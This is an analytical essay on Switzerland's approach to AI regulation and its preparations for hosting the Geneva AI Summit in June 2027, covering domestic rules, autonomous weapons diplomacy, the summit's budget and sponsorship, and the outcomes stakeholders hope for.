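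Companies can expect fewer duties than the state. In *Geneva as a stage*, an interview published by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), Schneider said the draft would focus on the public sector first, with targeted measures for private firms, for example on transparency. According to datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, the Federal Council also told parliament that the rules will mainly affect state bodies, but that companies will be accountable where their use of AI may affect fundamental rights. How many companies this includes will depend on the wording of the draft. It could cover a bank's credit checks and a landlord's software for choosing tenants.

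Voluntary measures are further along. In February 2026 Rösti chaired a meeting about industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). In October, OFCOM published a survey of what each federal office is doing about AI and a guide for associations and companies writing their own codes of conduct. The guide offers ready-made passages at three levels of detail. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* called the guide a toolbox, and companies face no penalty for not using it.

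In *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, the business federation economiesuisse welcomed the February 2025 decision and argued that existing law already provides the framework and needs only selective changes. It wants rules based on principles, which should last longer than rules about particular technologies. This position has some merit, because Swiss law on discrimination, liability and data protection already applies to decisions made with AI, and a detailed list of risky systems can go out of date within months.

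A sector approach works well only for risks that belong to one sector. A general-purpose model that can write code, give medical advice and help find security flaws has no single regulator. Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU must follow the AI Act anyway, so the lighter regime at home saves them less than it seems to. BFH's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, a brief from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, recommends taking EU law into account whatever Switzerland does.

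Critics have focused on the severe risks. Baptiste Hurni, a Social Democrat in the Council of States, the smaller chamber of parliament, argued in a newspaper column that "minimal" regulation is a maximum danger and that Switzerland has a decisive role to play (Hurni (2026), in *IA*). Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported that in early October members of the National Council from all parliamentary groups wanted global AI risks at the centre of the Geneva summit. These groups include the Swiss People's Party, to which Rösti belongs, so the demand does not come only from the left.

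Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat in the National Council, went furthest. With 14 co-signatories, she submitted a motion asking the government to use the 2027 summit to start a process towards a binding treaty to control severe risks from particularly capable AI. The Federal Council opposed the motion in November, although it partly shares the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Parliament can overrule it by passing the motion in both chambers, which would bind the government. The Federal Council is willing to join a binding treaty on human rights and AI but does not, for now, want to be instructed to start one on severe risks.

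The Swiss government has been stricter on online platforms. After the consultation on its platform law, it strengthened the planned protection of minors and added AI platforms to the bill, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023, since updated). The plans would also curb targeted advertising and make it possible to report more kinds of unlawful content, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland plans tougher social media rules to protect youth* (2026). Some chatbot providers may face binding Swiss rules under the platform law before the AI law is ready.

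### The Global Digital Compact and the first Dialogue

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. It is not binding, but it led the General Assembly to set up two bodies in August 2025 that deal only with non-military uses of AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess research on the opportunities and risks of AI without telling governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and NGOs discuss AI policy.

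Switzerland's clearest aim was to bring the new meeting to Geneva. Rösti told reporters that Geneva had competed with New York and that he was "rather proud" to have won the first edition, according to Corriere del Ticino's *IA* (2026). Switzerland has also long argued for including companies and NGOs in digital policy and for building on existing forums. In papers from May 2026, OFCOM, known in German as BAKOM (2026), traced the country's reputation in this field to the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003.

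More than 4,200 people attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for rapid regulation and warned that by 2030 data centres would have a larger carbon footprint than all but five countries. He also proposed a UN pact to protect children from AI, La Télé reported. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, co-chaired one of the four thematic panels. She wanted "common rules of the road" and thought they need not hold back innovation, according to Jefford (2026), in *Daily Brief*.

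The Dialogue is therefore a good place to hear what other countries think. It can't adopt rules, and governments don't have to change their policies afterwards.

### "Genuinely multi-stakeholder" and "minimal"

Rösti spoke on the first day for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty countries that Switzerland chaired in 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) quotes his call for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, in which companies, researchers and NGOs would shape the rules alongside governments. He also said that AI must be firmly anchored in human rights, and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. He added that the UN should set an example in its own use of AI.

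Two days later, speaking to the press about Switzerland's position, he welcomed international AI governance provided that it was "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). According to Corriere del Ticino, he said it was up to the UN to present minimal regulation, warned against overdoing it, and suggested that the industry set up a system to certify companies for good practice. He did not want the final message of the 2027 summit to focus on the threats from AI.

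The two statements are compatible, because the first is mostly about who takes part and the second about how much they should regulate. But the emphasis changed noticeably between Monday, when Rösti, speaking for forty countries, wanted governments to recognise the threats, and Wednesday, when he worried about a summit that dwelt on them. He also told AI for Good that Wednesday that responsible innovation and technological progress "reinforce one another" (Rösti). If so, it is harder to see why regulation should be kept to a minimum for innovation's sake.

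He used the word again in September at a forum in Bern, saying he wanted to protect innovation. He sounded less cautious than several heads of global technology companies, who had just called for a slowdown so that AI's dangers could be better understood, according to La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l’IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026).

Unlike Rösti, Cassis does not indicate in his speeches how strict the rules should be. His argument that politics must catch up with technology implies that governments should act early, but early rules can be light or strict. He leaves their content to the negotiators, perhaps partly because of his portfolio. Federal Councillors must also defend collective decisions in public, so his silence on "minimal" regulation is not evidence that he disagrees with Rösti.

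### Autonomous weapons

Cassis's department, the FDFA, has more of the responsibility for autonomous weapons because it represents Switzerland in disarmament talks. Switzerland bases its position on international humanitarian law, which governs how parties to a conflict may fight. The law requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and combatants, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions.

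In a working paper of March 2016, Switzerland proposed a "compliance-based" approach. The main question would be whether soldiers can use a weapon in line with their duties under humanitarian law, however advanced its software. The paper's broad definition of autonomous weapons included those that only partly replace a human in tasks governed by that law, above all in selecting and attacking targets. Given the technology of the time, the Swiss found it difficult to imagine a weapon that could reliably meet all these duties without any human control.

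Switzerland has since supported what diplomats call the two-tier approach:

- **Prohibit** weapons that nobody can use in accordance with humanitarian law, for instance because the operator cannot sufficiently predict or control their effects.
- **Regulate** all other autonomous weapons, for instance by limiting their targets, the area and length of time in which they operate, and by requiring that people can intervene.

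A warship's sentry gun that fires only at incoming missiles could fall into the second tier. A drone that searches a city for days and picks targets by criteria its operator doesn't understand would belong in the first.

One objection is that the first tier adds little, since a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already illegal. The United States has long argued that existing law is largely sufficient. Supporters reply that states disagree about what existing law requires of a machine, and that an explicit rule would settle how much human control is enough. I think they are right only if the rule is specific. A text that only repeats "in accordance with international law" would leave each army to decide for itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which is based in Geneva, wants a clearer rule and has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The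 Swiss test would permit some of these weapons.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

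The decision is a step forward and good news for Geneva, which keeps the talks after many states had begun discussing the subject at the General Assembly in New York. But the forum works by consensus, so either the United States or Russia can still block a treaty in 2028. Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026.

Cassis came closest to addressing autonomous weapons in his 2024 Security Council speech, but he did not say which weapons states should ban. Fondation pour Genève (2026), a private foundation that promotes the city, wants to put military AI on the agenda of the 2027 summit and notes that armies have deployed such weapons without waiting for diplomats to agree. Its proposal would cover military AI, which both the AI Convention and the Global Dialogue leave out. It could also make it harder for the United States and China to agree on anything else at the summit.

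### Light rules at home and the role of host

Swiss officials present the country's approach to AI law as an advantage for a host. SATW's *Genf als Bühne*, the German version of the Schneider interview, describes Switzerland as a fair mediator between the major power blocs that also wants to show the world its sector-based approach. Switzerland can talk to both Brussels and Washington more easily because it has copied neither. Rösti also presents Switzerland as a neutral broker, but acknowledges that it has little weight beside the United States and China, which he said hold about 90 per cent of the world's AI capacity.

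Experience suggests that a host doesn't need strict AI laws of its own. Britain had no general AI law when it held the first AI summit in 2023, but it still got the United States, China and the EU to sign a joint declaration on the risks. A host can also have opinions. Switzerland has argued for years for prohibiting some autonomous weapons, and other states still negotiate about them in Geneva.

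The Swiss position on AI is more awkward because Switzerland has a commercial interest. Rösti wants the summit to present the country as an attractive location for AI companies, and "minimal" rules are part of the attraction. Governments that want stronger rules, or that have suffered from AI systems built elsewhere, could reasonably question whether the host is neutral about the result. The delay in ratifying the convention adds to the awkwardness. Swiss consultations normally last at least three months, so the government may still be collecting comments on how to carry out the treaty, which its own ambassador helped to negotiate, when ministers arrive in Geneva in June 2027.

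## The Geneva AI summit of June 2027

Albert Rösti proposed a Geneva summit while attending the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He had 2026 in mind, but the government had not yet discussed the idea, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. The formal statement of intent followed on 25 June 2025. Switzerland would host the summit in 2027, a year after India's, and expected to pay for it from existing budgets and sponsorship, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025).

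No formal procedure exists for choosing a host, but by custom the current host has a large say in who comes next. Switzerland therefore had to win over India, and other countries were interested too. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal drafts from the two departments in charge, DETEC and the FDFA (UVEK and EDA in German), describes the campaign. Swiss officials had been in touch with the Indian organisers since December 2024 and co-chaired a working group for the Indian summit. The draft budget set aside CHF 130,000 for the bid, including a stand and a Swiss event in New Delhi.

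On 19 February 2026 President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next AI summit, and called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The summit will take place at Palexpo on 21 and 22 June 2027, dates that Rösti announced in July. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

The drafts state the motives more openly than the press releases do. They warn that UN headquarters was trying to move parts of digital policy from Geneva to New York, and that countries in the Gulf and in Europe were trying to attract international organisations. The summit is therefore partly meant to defend International Geneva, but the departments' first listed aim is to show off Swiss excellence in AI.

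### What the earlier summits did

Britain called the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss the dangers of rapidly improving AI. It produced a joint declaration on those risks and led to a regular international scientific report on AI safety. The Seoul summit of May 2024 was smaller, but 16 companies there promised to publish how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. In Paris, in February 2025, the subject shifted to opportunities and investment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. India's summit in February 2026, with the motto "People, Progress, Planet", concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI and ended with another voluntary declaration.

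None of the four summits produced binding rules. Seoul is the most encouraging precedent for Geneva, because companies made more specific promises there than in Paris, and UVEK and EDA propose the same format: a meeting of ministers rather than of presidents and prime ministers, as at Bletchley Park and in Paris. They chose this level to save money, while acknowledging that Seoul had attracted much less attention than the other two.

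### The plan of August 2026

On 12 August 2026 the Swiss Federal Council chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the summit. The two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to the council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government wants partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that last beyond the summit. It has deliberately kept the plan flexible to leave room for new developments, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

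The Federal Council also appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate. She headed CERN from 2016 to 2025 and now coordinates the whole project. Her job is to sharpen the summit's focus, attract senior participants and encourage initiatives that could produce results. At CERN she worked with governments that share the cost of machines none of them would build alone. That experience should help her more with partnerships than with rules.

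DETEC leads the preparations, and the FDFA's formal role has shrunk. In June 2025 the plan was for the two departments to organise the summit jointly. By January 2026 DETEC was preparing it "with the support of" the FDFA, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). In August the FDFA appeared as one of DETEC's partners, alongside Parmelin's economics department.

Rösti's communications office leads the project, but staff from both his department and the FDFA run the individual strands of work. The FDFA lobbied India at several levels from autumn 2025, and its unit for Switzerland's image abroad works on the publicity. Ambassador Markus Reubi leads the project within the FDFA, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

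The two-day summit at Palexpo is the core of a longer programme. A series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" is already under way, and the business association digitalswitzerland is planning a large side event on trustworthy AI (*Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*, 2026). The organisers hope to bring more than 10,000 people to Geneva over the week, but only invited guests can attend the summit itself.

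### A small budget

The main event will cost nearly CHF 6 million, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Britain spent about CHF 43 million on its Bletchley Park summit, by the Swiss departments' count, and France spent 13 million euros on its own, excluding security. Geneva saves money because it already has the conference facilities and does not have to protect heads of state. It also planned to share costs with the ITU's AI for Good summit, due the same week.

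Even this modest sum was hard to raise. DETEC offered CHF 2 million and the FDFA about CHF 1.4 million in staff and services, which left a gap of roughly CHF 2 million. The departments told the Federal Council that Switzerland could not hold the summit without this money. By December 2025 they had pledges of CHF 2.5 million from cantons, companies, foundations and universities, though CHF 750,000 of that was still only verbal.

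The draft budget of that month allocates CHF 1 million to renting and running Palexpo and CHF 575,000 to communication. About five working groups, which were supposed to achieve concrete progress before the summit, get CHF 85,000 for preparatory meetings, which covers video calls and one meeting in Geneva per group. The draft omits officials' salaries, so it understates the effort, but one meeting is very little time to draft an agreement between governments.

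Rösti is confident the summit will succeed despite its rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He may well be right about the event itself, since Geneva regularly hosts large conferences. The limited preparation is a better reason for doubt than the comparison with Britain.

Sponsorship raises a separate problem. The Swiss Federal Council has ruled that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. But under the sponsorship terms in the released papers, anyone who pays CHF 250,000 or more gets a panel seat in the official programme and two places at a dinner for senior executives. Although a panel seat doesn't let a company write the agenda, it does give the company a hearing that a small NGO can't afford.

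### ICAIN and access to computing power

La Télé reported in July that Switzerland also wants the summit to address how developing countries can take part in AI. Switzerland's main contribution so far is the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN). The FDFA, the technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, and several international partners launched it in Davos in January 2024.

Training an AI model takes powerful computers, which researchers in poorer countries often lack even when they have local data and a useful problem to work on. ICAIN offers them time on two of the world's most powerful supercomputers and help from AI specialists in Europe and Africa. It began with three pilot projects with Data Science Africa, an organisation that trains and connects African data scientists, to help farming cope with climate change. For 2024 it planned to set rules for choosing projects and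 to run a further pilot on the quality of weather data, according to the FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024).

The network was still active in April 2026, when Katharina Frey, who had worked on its launch at the FDFA, represented it at a workshop for the summit. Its results are hard to judge because the launch announcement set no targets for computing time, numbers of researchers or finished projects. To impress developing countries in 2027, Switzerland would have to show how much computing time African researchers received and whether any farmers are better off.

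Swiss resources could also support only limited growth at ICAIN. Several respondents to a consultation on the summit complained that Switzerland lacks certified computing capacity for private or regulated data, such as hospital records. A scientist can build and test a model on a borrowed research supercomputer, but a health ministry that wants to use the model every day needs a different kind of service.

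### Cassis's part

After the decision of June 2025, Cassis and Rösti backed the summit in a joint letter to possible partners. They presented it as a chance for Switzerland to make "a concrete and constructive contribution to the development of international rules" and to strengthen Geneva as a hub for digital governance. They were asking for money, so the letter's cheerful tone is unsurprising, and it does not mention any danger from AI.

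Cassis has not made the summit one of his themes. The departments wanted to open their publicity campaign at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, but Cassis did not mention the summit in his speech on Geneva there. The government confirmed its plans for the summit eight days later.

Cassis's role will probably grow in 2027, when he is likely to be President. As of 5 December 2026, he is foreign minister and parliament has yet to elect him to the presidency. *Bundesratswahl* (Hagen, 2026) gives 9 December as the date of the vote, and parliament will also choose Parmelin's successor in the Federal Council that day. A surprise is unlikely, since the office rotates by custom. *SVP macht Cassis` Pläne für das Bundesratsfoto kaputt* (Fluri, 2026) already treats his presidency as settled and describes his plans for the government's official photograph.

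As President, Cassis would be the natural person to welcome the guests and speak for Switzerland, as Parmelin did in New Delhi. This would give him his largest audience yet for his argument that diplomats should act before a technology arrives. DETEC and Gianotti would still control the agenda. If presidents and prime ministers came after all, Cassis would host them, and the departments expect the extra security and protocol to cost several million francs.

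### What people want from the summit

Netzwoche reported in September that Rösti considers attracting investment in AI the most important aim. He saw innovation as mainly the job of business and research, and trust as the job of the state, which should contribute through international cooperation.

The people the government consulted want the summit to produce something they can use afterwards. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) draws on a round table with 42 participants and on 52 written submissions. The participants included researchers, NGOs, officials and staff of Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, and the organisers do not claim the group is representative. Many were tired of summits that produce principles and no action. They asked for toolkits, templates for auditing AI systems, and "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI under a regulator's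 supervision. They also recommended creating a follow-up mechanism before the summit starts.

This is sensible advice for a host with little money and less than a year left. The consultation report does not follow all of it, because it calls for a small number of priorities and then makes fifteen recommendations. It also rejects a universal treaty process. Its five priority areas include human rights and humanitarian law, under which it proposes work on military AI, but they do not include severe risks from highly capable systems. It covers safety mostly through tools such as test benchmarks, incident reports and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

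Others want the summit to deal with those risks directly. Fondation pour Genève (2026) describes a growing fear that AI will escape its inventors like Frankenstein's creature, and hopes for clear rules that do not stifle innovation. Gerhard Andrey (2026), a Green member of the National Council, warned in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* against a summit that produces only a group photo. He wants an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and dangerous chemicals. He also wants independent testing of AI models, because their makers now largely check their own products.

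Cassis suggests that Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could examine AI systems, and that Geneva could do for the most critical AI what Basel does for large banks. The Basel comparison is useful because the banking committee there issues standards without legal force, which national authorities then write into their own rules. But those authorities already had power over their banks when they began to cooperate, and few governments have comparable supervisors for AI developers.

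Andrey and members of all the other parliamentary groups set out this ambition and requested funds for it in identical motions. Andrey reports that the Federal Council hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept them. It opposes Linda de Ventura's separate motion for a process towards a binding treaty, the only demand that would commit the government to seeking new international law.

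### Possible results and their force

The brochure for partners speaks of "declarations or agreements". Together with the other proposals, this gives six kinds of result:

| Possible result | Legal force | Place of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Closing declaration | None | Anything from one sentence to the main theme |
| Partnerships and joint initiatives | Whatever the partners agree among themselves | Depends on the project |
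| Toolkits, audit templates and sandboxes | Voluntary | Tests and incident reports, mainly for everyday uses |
| Independent testing of AI models | Voluntary unless a government or customer requires it | Central |
| A standing forum on the Basel model | Standards that states may write into law | Central |
| Start of talks on a treaty about severe risks | None at first, binding later on states that ratify | Central |

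The first three fit the government's plan and are the most likely. Ambassador Thomas Schneider gave the reasoning in New Delhi, arguing that no single institution or instrument can govern AI (Schneider, 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). He compared AI to engines and the machines they drive, which are governed by thousands of separate norms. Switzerland would look for areas where countries already share a vision and would act only as facilitator.

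His comparison leaves more room for binding rules than he suggests. He acknowledges that countries have harmonised rules for aeroplanes more than for cars. They did so through a treaty and a specialised UN agency, because aircraft cross borders and accidents can kill hundreds of people. A treaty limited to the most dangerous AI systems could leave everything else to national and sectoral rules.

Independent testing looks like the most useful safety result the summit could achieve. It suits the theme of trust, and a group of willing states could begin without waiting for the United States and China to agree on a treaty. The testers would still need access to the models, which Switzerland cannot force foreign companies to give. They would also need funding after June 2027, when responsibility for the next summit passes to the United Arab Emirates.
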